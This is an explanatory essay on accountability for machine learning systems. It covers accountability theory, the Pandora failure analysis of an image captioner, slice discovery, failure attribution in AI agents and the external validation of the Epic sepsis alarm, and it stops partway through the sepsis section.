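# Accountability for machine learning systems in the open world

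## What accountability means, and what changes outside the laboratory

A machine learning system is a computer program that derives its decision rule from examples. People choose the examples and the learning method, but no programmer writes the rule, and sometimes nobody can explain it. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients at risk, banks use them to judge loan applications, and police forces use them to search for faces. When a system's failure harms someone, accountability concerns who has to explain what happened, to whom, and with what consequences. Computer scientists approach this question by studying how systems fail, while political theorists, moral philosophers and lawyers ask who owes an answer.

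*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018), a paper from Microsoft Research, argues that accountability requires a deep understanding of how a system behaves and fails. Machine learning was then moving out of the laboratory into what the paper calls the open world, the conditions of real use, where nobody has fixed the inputs, users or consequences in advance. The paper argues that common evaluation practice gives only a superficial view of a system, because it reduces performance over a whole test set to a single score. Failure analysis aims to identify which inputs a system fails on and which of its parts cause the failures.

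According to the paper, such knowledge has three uses. It helps the developer, the organisation that builds the system, decide what to improve. It lets the developer tell others how reliable the system is in different settings, especially the deployer, the organisation that uses it. It also lets both of them specify human oversight, the arrangement by which a person can notice, correct or stop what the system does. The paper briefly mentions a face recogniser that makes more mistakes on old men with glasses. An overall error rate would not reveal this weakness. A developer who knows about it can collect more photographs of such men, and a deployer who knows about it can warn its staff, who can then look twice at those matches.

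Nushi and colleagues built their method, Pandora, for system designers. A designer could use it to understand every failure and still tell nobody, leaving outsiders no better able to question the design or demand a remedy. Nushi and colleagues' claim covers what an account has to contain, but not who gives it or who may demand it, which are questions for political science.

### An actor and a forum

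The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to render a count of what they possessed. Today, citizens expect the authorities to account to them. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, recounts this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) because he thinks the word has lost its usefulness by becoming a pleasant term for good government in general. He proposed a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

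Each part of the definition excludes something. An organisation that publishes information for the general public is not thereby accountable, because it has addressed no particular forum. Nor is one that is free to say whatever it likes, or nothing, because it has no obligation. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise it is merely sharing information, but these need not be legal penalties. A ruined career counts, and he cites Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public standing collapsed after allegations of nepotism. An ombudsman with no power to punish can still be a forum, because a parliament may act on what the ombudsman finds.

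Bovens defined accountability with the institutions of the European Union in mind. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) applied his definition to machine learning and drew from it four questions that must be answered for any accountability arrangement to work.

- *Who is accountable?* The answer may include people who did not directly cause the harm, such as a company officer or a government buyer, because they have the money, the rank or the ability to explain.
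- *For what?* Injury and damage to property are the familiar cases. Loss of privacy and manipulation are harms that courts do not always recognise.
- *To whom?* The people who suffered the harm belong in the forum, and so may those who act for them or watch on the public's behalf: lawyers, journalists, regulators, elected officials.
- *Under which circumstances?* This concerns what exactly the actor owes the forum, which depends on the norms of the relationship between them.

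The paper also adds a moral condition that the political definition lacks. Whoever is to blame for a harm should almost always be among the accountable actors, and whoever suffered it should almost always have a place in the forum. This condition matters because a regulator and a company can have a perfectly good accountability relationship that doesn't include the people who were harmed.

People often use three other words as synonyms for accountability, and transparency is the closest in meaning. Bovens calls it a prerequisite for accountability, since a forum needs information, but nobody in particular has to scrutinise what an organisation discloses. With machine learning, disclosure may not even be informative. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that a machine learning system's source code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned from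 its data.

Responsibility is wider than accountability. An engineer may be responsible for a flaw, in the sense that she caused it, without ever meeting anyone entitled to ask her about it, while a chief executive may have to answer for a flaw he had never heard of. Liability is a duty to compensate, and a company can pay a claim in full without explaining what happened. Writers on computing frequently confuse liability with responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, and the debate about who pays then leaves no room for other questions.

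### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. She held that a person is to blame for a harm only if they caused it and their action was faulty, and she described four barriers that keep blameworthy people from stepping forward. In 2022 Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers and found that machine learning had, on the whole, made them higher.

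The problem of *many hands* is that when many people contribute to a product, the person whose act came just before a harm is often not the one who made the decisive choice. Companies divide decisions among departments, teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds more stages. One group defines the task and selects the data, another picks a type of model, others train many versions and keep the one with the best score, and someone else monitors it in use. A bias can enter with the data and grow in later stages. Many developers also adapt a general-purpose model trained by a large company to a narrow job, so one of their components is itself the work of many people. If that component causes harm, it may be unclear whether the supplier should have said more clearly what the model was fit for or the buyer should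 have checked. The 2022 paper treats tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve. Failure analysis is clearly useful here because it connects a system's failures to failures in its parts.

*"Bugs"* are a barrier to accountability because they serve as an excuse. Programmers have long treated errors as a natural hazard of software, and if an error was unavoidable, nobody was at fault. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a common example, and Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25* uses it to teach Nissenbaum's barriers. The machine was used on patients on the strength of its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software error gave some of them unsafe doses, and Kroll and colleagues count six accidents and three deaths. Engineers and operators were so confident in the machine that they did not recognise the problem even after several of the accidents.

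The excuse that errors are inevitable was fairly easy to see through in 1996. It is harder now, because a learned model is a statistical device that will make some mistakes. Engineers even distrust a model with a perfect score, since it has probably been fitted too closely to its training examples. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. As long as it meets that figure in use, its developers can describe every missed tumour as expected. If its accuracy falls below 94%, they can call the problem a bug without saying whether the cause was negligence or a change in the patients. Still, people do revise their idea of what is inevitable. When models were found to discriminate, researchers mostly traced the discrimination to unbalanced training data and worked on methods to correct for it, rather than accepting it as unavoidable.

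People also blame *the computer* itself, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is a cause, but it has no intentions and cannot answer for anything. Calling systems intelligent and autonomous makes this mistake more tempting. According to an article on AIhub, explaining a current system's failure by its "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment.

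Air Canada came close to this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the page the answer linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of $1,630.36 and applied for the lower fare. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

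Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline is responsible for everything on its website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada never told the tribunal what sort of chatbot it was, so it may not have used machine learning, but this did not affect the ruling. The case shows that a company can be held liable without any failure analysis. Moffatt won compensation even though the decision contains nothing on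 why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or how many other passengers had relied on it.

The remaining barrier, *ownership without liability*, is the combination of strong property rights in software with licence terms that disclaim responsibility for what the software does. Sellers of machine learning systems have kept both practices. Some cite trade secrecy to refuse access to independent auditors. Some makers of physical machines, such as robots and self-driving cars, have made a scapegoat of the person at the controls. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms that many people contribute to: the party best placed to prevent the harm would pay, and the victim would not have to prove fault. This would take the cost off the victim without obliging anyone to find out how the system fails, although a company that pays for every failure has a good reason to investigate.

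### What a score measures

An account of a system's failures usually starts with numbers, which a forum must understand before it can question them. For example, a diagnostic system might examine 1,000 patients, 40 of them ill and 960 well. It flags 70 patients as ill, of whom 30 are ill and 40 are well.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers among all patients | 950 of 1,000, or 95% |
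| Sensitivity | Ill patients whom the system flags | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Specificity | Well patients whom the system leaves alone | 920 of 960, or about 96% |
| Positive predictive value | Flagged patients who really are ill | 30 of 70, or about 43% |

A doctor who knew only the 95% figure might be surprised that most of the alarms are false. Accuracy is a weak measure when illness is rare. A system that never flagged anybody would be right about all 960 well patients and have an accuracy of 96%.

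Most such systems give each patient a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also causes more false alarms for well ones. Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is useful for comparing two systems in the laboratory, but a hospital has to pick a threshold, and it can't work out from the AUC alone how many alarms will follow or how many of them will be false.

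All of these are aggregate scores. Nushi and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that is 95% accurate but that some patients would find highly unreliable, because most of its errors fall on one under-represented group. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to such a group, and that 40 of the system's 50 errors occur among them. The system is then right about 60 of those 100 patients (60%) and 890 of the other 900 (about 99%).

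A slice is a subset of inputs with something in common, like this group of patients. An evaluator who measured each slice separately would find the problem immediately, but the group's 60% accuracy would not show which kinds of errors its members faced. Across all patients, the system made 40 false alarms and missed ten illnesses. If the group's 40 errors are all false alarms, its members go through needless tests. If they include the ten missed illnesses, every ill patient whom the system wrongly declared healthy came from this group.

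The example also makes it hard to say whether the developer is accountable only to the 40 patients about whom the system was wrong or to all 100, who ran the higher risk. Cooper and colleagues raise this difficulty but do not resolve it.

### What the open world changes

A test score estimates how well a system will do on cases like those in the test. Developers usually take their test cases from the same collection as their training cases, so the estimate is good as long as the cases the system meets in use resemble that collection. When the inputs in use differ in make-up from those in training, engineers call this distribution shift.

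Distribution shift can make a system's positive results less reliable even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the imaginary diagnostic system moves to a clinic where 20 patients in 1,000 are ill, half as many as before, it catches 15 ill patients and raises about 41 false alarms per 1,000 patients. Its positive predictive value drops from 43% to about 27%. If the clinic also has older patients or a different scanner, sensitivity and specificity may well fall too.

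Users adapt to a system, and a fixed test set cannot reproduce this. Kroll and colleagues note that tax cheats and terrorists would change their behaviour if they learned the rule that selects people for audits or security checks. Honest users adapt too. A clerk who has found a tool's answers correct for six months will probably stop checking them.

Testing can also miss rare cases. If a dangerous kind of input turns up once in 10,000 uses, a random test set of 1,000 cases will contain no example of it about nine times out of ten. A system used a million times a year will encounter it about 100 times.

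A test set supplies the true answer for every case, but in real use that answer often arrives late or never. A bank learns within a few years whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but it never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid theirs. A patient whom a system wrongly passed as healthy may fall ill a year later and go to another hospital. Some kinds of error therefore stay hidden, and a deployer who counts only the visible ones will overrate the system. The developers of the imaginary skin cancer detector could notice a fall from 94% only if somebody had established which moles were malignant. The gap between test and use is wider still for the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, because there is often no agreed right answer.

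This matters for accountability because, as Bovens defines it, the actor answers after the event, and somebody must already have recorded what happened. Post-deployment monitoring is the systematic collection of evidence on how a system performs while it is in use. If neither the developer nor the deployer does it, a regulator or a court may ask the right questions and find that nobody knows the answers.

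### Verifying the procedure instead

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that accountability does not require a deep understanding of the system and is feasible even when its details are "not fully known or must be kept secret". Their central idea is procedural regularity, which means that an authority announces a set of rules beforehand and applies them consistently. For example, someone whom the tax office has picked for an audit wants to know whether the rule picked her or an official with a grudge did. Publishing the rule would not settle this, because she could not tell whether the office had used it, and it would also help tax cheats.

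Cryptography lets an authority prove that it followed a fixed rule without revealing the rule. Before it decides any cases, the authority publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal that hides the rule but would expose any later attempt to replace it. After each decision, it can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the sealed rule, applied to this person's data, gives this result, without disclosing the rule or the data. An overseer can check the proof without seeing or understanding the rule. One worked example is the United States' diversity visa lottery, which also needs a way to show that the random draw was fair.

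In Bovens's terms this is a real gain, because an institution can no longer plead secrecy or complexity when a forum asks whether it followed its own rules. "Accountable Algorithms" adds that fielding a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision for which somebody can be made to answer. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it assigns to a technology an obligation that only people can have. That objection applies to the paper's title more than to its argument, in which the authorities bear the burden of proof before the public and its overseers.

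Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the more serious limit themselves, which is that a rule an institution applies consistently may still be a bad rule. The diagnostic system with the 50 errors would pass their test because it applied one rule to all 1,000 patients, but even a flawless proof of that would not help the group with 60% accuracy. They also describe techniques for checking the substance of decisions, including non-discrimination, but somebody has to specify what to check. The law names some properties in advance, such as equal treatment of men and women. No statute mentions old men with glasses, so a forum will hear about failures that affect them only if someone has looked for those failures.

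Failure analysis in turn depends on procedure. Kroll and colleagues remark in a footnote that verifying an algorithm's properties is fruitless if nobody can establish that the algorithm made the decision. A hospital might publish its diagnostic system's error rate for every group of patients, but the figures would be of very little use if the supplier had replaced the model the month before.

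## An image captioning system: finding where and how it fails

Nushi and colleagues tested Pandora on a program that writes one-sentence captions for photographs. It was among the winners of a 2015 captioning contest, and its design became the basis for applications that describe pictures to people with impaired sight. Those users cannot check a caption against the picture, so someone else has to find out when the captions are wrong.

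The system runs three components in sequence. A *visual detector* lists words that seem to fit the photograph, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 common words, and gives each a confidence score. A *language model* uses these words, but not the photograph, to generate the 500 most likely captions. A *caption reranker* then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one. In one example, a man is in mid-air on a snowboard. The detector lists "snowboard" with a score of 0.96 and "skis" with 0.71. The language model rates "A man riding skis on a snowy mountain" as the more likely sentence, but the reranker correctly picks "A man flying through the air on a snowboard". When a final caption is wrong, any one of the three components, or all of them together, may have caused the error.

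### How Pandora works

Pandora starts with human judgements. Nushi and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs at random from MSCOCO, a public collection with five human captions for each photograph. Automatic scores measure how closely a new caption matches those five, which doesn't always reflect whether people find it satisfactory. The team therefore showed online workers each photograph with the system's caption and asked whether the caption would adequately describe it to a visually impaired person. Workers also corrected each component's output. They added and removed words in the detector's list, flagged clumsy or absurd sentences from the language model, and chose up to three good captions from the reranker's ten best.

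Next, a clustering algorithm groups the photographs by content. It treats each photograph as a list of objects and repeatedly merges the most similar groups, which produced 30 clusters with themes such as kitchens, tennis and trains. For each cluster, Pandora trains a small decision tree, a series of simple questions about a photograph that leads to a prediction of whether people will find its caption satisfactory. A designer can read the questions and open the end of any branch to see the photographs that ended up there. Finally, Pandora ranks the features by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This helps because a tree often leaves out a feature that overlaps with one it has already used.

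A tree can draw on four kinds of features, and Nushi and colleagues call the results "views".

| | Data from people | Data from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Content view: when does it fail? | Objects and activities that people think the caption should mention | Objects and activities on the detector's list |
| Component view: how does it fail? | Quality of each component's output, as people judge it | Each component's own confidence scores |

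The views built on human data compare the system's output with the truth, and Nushi and colleagues suggest using the human-data version of the content view to report performance to customers. These views can't be used on a new photograph that nobody has labelled. The views built on system data need no labels once the trees are trained, so a developer could use them to predict a bad caption as the system produces it and pass the photograph to a person.

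### What the clusters revealed

Workers found 57.8% of the captions satisfactory. The paper gives results for ten of the 30 clusters, where the share of satisfactory captions ranges from 45.5% for pictures of men with phones, ties or hats to 100% for vegetables. Nine of the ten are above 57.8%, so the 20 unreported clusters probably contain many of the bad captions.

Comparing human data with system data exposed a fault. Captions were satisfactory for 80% of the photographs that showed baseball according to the workers, but for only 62.8% of those that looked like baseball scenes according to the detector's list. The detector apparently reports baseball words for many pictures that have nothing to do with baseball. When its list for such a picture also included "kite", the caption was usually wrong.

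Cats were a more extreme case. The detector reported a cat in 20% of the photographs, but only 3.8% contained one. Even if it found every real cat, at least four out of five of its cat reports were false. When "cat" appears on the list, the detector is therefore usually wrong, and a designer can treat the word as a warning without knowing the cause of the error.

Other findings needed interpretation. In the kitchen cluster, captions often failed when somebody in the picture was standing. Nushi and colleagues looked at those pictures and concluded that "standing" was too general, because people prefer captions that mention cooking or preparing food. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess based on a few pictures.

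### How well the trees predict failure

A tree that describes failures correctly should also predict them on new photographs. Nushi and colleagues checked this by cross-validation, training each tree on four fifths of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every photograph had been used for testing. With content features from human data, a single tree for all 1,000 photographs was right 59.7% of the time, hardly better than the 57.8% achieved by always guessing "satisfactory". Separate trees for each cluster reached 75.6%. For comparison, individual workers agreed with the majority verdict 84.1% of the time.

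Part of the increase from 59.7% to 75.6% may come from the clustering alone rather than from the trees. For example, 77.4% of the train captions were satisfactory, so guessing "satisfactory" for every train caption would be right 77.4% of the time without a tree. A fairer test compares each tree with always guessing the most common label in its cluster.

| Cluster | Best constant guess | Tree with content features | Tree with component features |
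|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboarding | 75.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Kitchen | 58.6% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Tennis | 65.6% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Desk | 72.4% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Man | 54.5% | 67.5% | 84.2% |
| Baseball | 80.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Waterfront | 60.4% | 67.0% | 75.0% |
| City scene | 66.7% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Trains | 77.4% | 77.5% | 83.3% |
| Vegetables | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By this test, the content tree for snowboarding is useful, and the one for trains adds nothing. On a simple average over the ten clusters, the constant guess gets 71% and the content trees get 81%, so the trees help overall. For pictures of men, the state of the components predicts failure much better than the content does, which supports Nushi and colleagues' view that the two kinds of features complement each other.

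Even these gains rest on few photographs. Dividing a thousand photographs into 30 clusters gives an average of about 33 each, and the published percentages are consistent with clusters of roughly that size. For example, 17 satisfactory captions out of 29 would give the kitchen cluster's 58.6%. With so few photographs, the true rate for kitchens could plausibly be from about 41% to 77%. If the kitchen and baseball clusters that Nushi and colleagues contrast each have about 30 photographs, the difference between them falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In a cluster of 33, the snowboarding tree's gain of 20 percentage points amounts to six or seven photographs.

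### Choosing what to repair

A designer who read about the false cats and kites would probably decide to improve the detector, and the captioning system's designers had assumed that this would help most. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) had already tested that assumption on the same system in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, and Pandora later reused their data.

The researchers simulated a better detector, because building one just to see whether it helps would be expensive. Workers corrected the detector's word lists by hand. The researchers then ran the rest of the system on the corrected lists, and workers judged the new captions. The researchers repeated this process for the other two components, separately and in combination.

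| Simulated repair | Satisfactory captions | Cost of the human corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | none |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | $900 |
| Caption reranker | 73.6% | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | $1,600 |

Judging the captions cost another $250. Corrections to the reranker produced the largest gain and were the cheapest. Corrections to the language model accounted for more than half of the money spent on corrections and produced a gain of 1.5 points, because most captions with faulty language had other faults too. Even a perfect reranker would be limited, because for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found no good caption among its ten best.

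These figures show how much the system would improve if a component's output were as good as human corrections, but not how hard such a component would be to build. The study therefore suggests also simulating imperfect repairs by using only some of the corrections.

Repairing one component may not improve the whole system, because each component depends on the others. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had given "blender" a low score of 0.57, the language model had nevertheless put it into an odd sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. It makes little sense to attribute the error to any one component.

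A correct repair can make a caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. The language model treated a teddy bear with glasses as an unlikely combination, and when the list contained only the prominent words, it produced a caption about a person instead. Across all the photographs, correcting only the objects in the detector's lists raised satisfaction to 69.1%, while correcting only the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. That drop is about seven photographs and could be chance. Still, the language model often failed to make a sensible sentence from a corrected activity, producing, for example, "A woman holding an office".

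From these results Nushi and colleagues derived several repairs:

- Most of the detector's mistakes are false reports, so engineers should make it more selective, but they should improve the language model at the same time or much of the benefit will be lost.
- The reranker often chooses sentences with words that the detector scored low. Engineers could give more weight to how well a caption matches the photograph.
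- Engineers can filter out faulty phrases immediately. The system repeats itself so much that the faults workers had marked in captions for 1,000 photographs would remove 16.1% of the top captions across a set of 40,504.

Pandora's feature ranking is consistent with the results of the simulated repairs. Among the human judgements of components, the best predictor of failure was whether workers liked any of the reranker's ten best captions, followed by how many of the detector's objects were correct. Both studies use the same data, so this is not independent confirmation. The methods also differ in that Pandora identifies what tends to accompany a failure, while a simulated repair tests whether changing it would help.

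### Slices nobody has labelled

Pandora groups photographs by the objects in them, so a weakness that depends more on lighting or camera angle could be spread thinly over many clusters. Researchers have since developed more general methods, called *slice discovery*, that search unlabelled data for groups of inputs on which a model does badly.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example of why this matters. Some models for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors typically insert to treat the condition. Such models often fail on patients without a drain, and a missed diagnosis could kill them. A hospital would want to measure accuracy for these patients separately, but it may have no record of which X-rays show a drain.

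Their method, Domino, first turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs have similar numbers. It then looks for groups of similar inputs with many errors. The model that makes the embeddings can also embed text, so Domino can find a phrase that matches each group. To test it, Eyuboglu and colleagues constructed 1,235 cases, each with a known slice where a model did badly. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, and earlier methods in no more than 23%. A developer therefore has little reason to conclude that a model has no failing slices just because such a tool didn't find any.

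After a tool finds a slice, someone still has to interpret it. If the tool returns 20 photographs of stop signs, a person has to notice that most of them show snow and conclude that the model fails in snow. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs. Some groups came from Domino, some came from another tool called PlaneSpot, and some were drawn at random from the model's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then collected more photographs that fitted each description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

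The students' descriptions were correct for 73% of the Domino groups, 49% of the PlaneSpot groups and 35% of the random ones. Only Domino did clearly better than random grouping, since the difference for PlaneSpot could be due to chance. Three students saw each group, and they did not all give the same description for 75% of the groups from the two tools.

More troublingly, descriptions were no more reliable when the groups seemed to make sense. A description that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the tools' groups. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the tools look for errors. They may pick out the few snowy photographs on which a model fails and leave out the many on which it succeeds. A company that acted on the result could spend months collecting snowy photographs and gain nothing. Pandora's explanation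 about standing cooks fits the failures, but it also has to be tested on new pictures.

Newer methods deal with parts of this problem. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose reasons for failure, then tests each one statistically. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduced human labour by choosing which examples a person should check. For several slices of toxic comments, their method needed only 2–10% of the labels, but people had defined those slices beforehand.

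### Models without readable components

Pandora needs components whose output people can read. A large language model has no such components, and Nushi and colleagues left systems without them to future work. Recent methods examine the model's answers instead.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each test question requires, groups similar skills into a tree from broad to narrow, and looks for branches where the model under test does badly. On a mathematics test, GPT-4o mini answered 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements correctly, but only 49.1% of those that required trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Engineers cannot fix this weakness by replacing a component, but they can train the model further on such questions. In the paper's experiment, training data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found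 raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general.

EvalTree shows when a model fails but not how. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read wrong answers, compare them with correct ones where it can, and name the first major mistake in each. The paper derives 17 types of error from about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models. On three difficult tests of reasoning and knowledge, about 44% of the errors were mainly miscalculations, miscounts or omissions of something the question asked for, rather than failures of reasoning. A developer who saw only the low scores might work on reasoning and overlook these other errors.

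The evidence for these labels is weaker than Pandora's, because a second language model did most of the checking. It chose the assigned label over a random alternative 92% of the time, but this is a fairly easy test. The labels also describe only the mistakes in an answer's text, without explaining what inside the model caused those mistakes.

With AI agents, the steps are readable again. In an agent, a language model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, and several agents often work together. Their log resembles the captioning pipeline but has far more steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The simulated repairs use the same idea, but here three experts identified the decisive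 errors by reading 184 logs, which took them 84 hours in all. They were unsure about 15–30% of their initial answers. The best automatic method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time.

Newer models do better, though not well enough to rely on. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on logs from the same collection. The models found the right step in 43–52% of the short logs and 25–39% of the long ones. The percentages for the long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs. If so, the best model found four more errors than the worst.

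Mistakes can be hard to trace because they spread. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a later step can look more faulty than the original error because it inherits that error. Rerunning the task can help separate the two. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that repeats a single step, lets the agent continue, and measures how much the chance of failure changes. The evidence for this tool so far comes from artificial cases with a known cause.

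*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure has a single decisive step. Three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another might find it acceptable to start by writing code. The paper concludes that language models score low on this task mainly because the tests accept only one answer. If that is right, a developer who blames a failure on one step may be giving only one of several reasonable explanations. A regulator or court should then ask what else the system could have done, and who decided that it should work that way.

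### Many comparisons on little data

In a search for weak slices, some groups will look bad by chance. If a developer tests 30 clusters at the usual 5% significance level and none of them is really different, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%. Searches over combinations of attributes cover many more groups. Old men with glasses, the example from Nushi and colleagues' paper, are defined by three attributes, and 20 yes-or-no attributes give 9,120 such groups.

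*SubROC* (2025) uses two standard precautions. It searches for weak groups in one part of the data and tests them on another, and it applies a stricter standard when it tests more groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags, for example to 10%. The rationale is that a false warning does less harm than a false assurance that a system works for everyone. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that EvalTree does not correct for the number of tests and leaves users to adjust its threshold.

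Strict standards make it harder to detect weaknesses that affect small groups. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs of people, of whom half are men, a fifth are old and a fifth wear glasses, and that these attributes are unrelated. Only 20 photographs would show old men with glasses. If the system's error rate were 20% for them and 10% for everyone else, it would make about four errors on them instead of two, and no statistical test could reliably tell this difference from chance. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which studies clinical AI, also found that the ability to detect differences fell sharply as groups became more specific, and that standard significance tests were unreliable for very small groups. The most direct remedy is to collect more data from the small groups, but a developer has to suspect a weakness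 before knowing which data to collect.

None of these corrections can reveal a failure on inputs that the test set doesn't contain. *ProbeLLM* (2026) tries to reach some of these inputs by generating new questions from existing tests. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) argues that reports from users are better suited than Pandora to finding failures absent from the training and test data, and that developers can then use methods like Pandora to check how widespread a reported failure is. But users can only report failures they recognise, and a blind person who is told that a photograph shows a cat usually can't tell whether that is wrong.

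## A hospital sepsis alarm: reliability claimed and reliability measured

Unlike a blind user of the captioning system, a hospital can check an alarm against what later happened to the patient. Hundreds of American hospitals used an alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model for up to three years before researchers published a large study that made this check. The alarm was much less accurate in their test than its developer had told customers.

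Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to public health figures that Malcom quotes in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival, but early sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses. An alarm that recognised it a few hours before doctors did would therefore be very valuable.

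The developer, Epic Systems, sells the software hospitals use to keep patient records. The first version of its model is a logistic regression. It multiplies facts from the record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication, by weights learned from past patients, then adds up the results. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts the staff.

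### How the alarm reached hospitals

Epic released the model in 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic trained it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Academic researchers had already built many sepsis models, but few hospitals had adopted them. Record vendors supplied hospitals with models instead, because they could put an alarm into software that clinicians had open all day. More than half of American hospitals and health systems already used Epic's record software, and federal regulation was loose.

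Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's health system. He noticed that vendors disclosed little about how their tools worked or performed. His hospital had licensed Epic's sepsis model, which the company described to customers as highly accurate, but nobody had independently validated it.

The model lacked external validation, which is a test by other people on data from a place the developer did not use. Testing on data from a new hospital shows whether the model has learned something about sepsis in general or only about the patients and record-keeping of the hospitals whose data trained it. Outside testers also choose what counts as a success, and that choice mattered a great deal in this case.

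### What the Michigan team measured

Wong, Otles, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. The team assessed the model by its AUC, which measures how well it ranks cases with sepsis above those without; random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

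The hospital raised an alarm at a score of 6 or more. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. For 1,000 hospitalisations, 70 of them with sepsis, those rates give roughly these results.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
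| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

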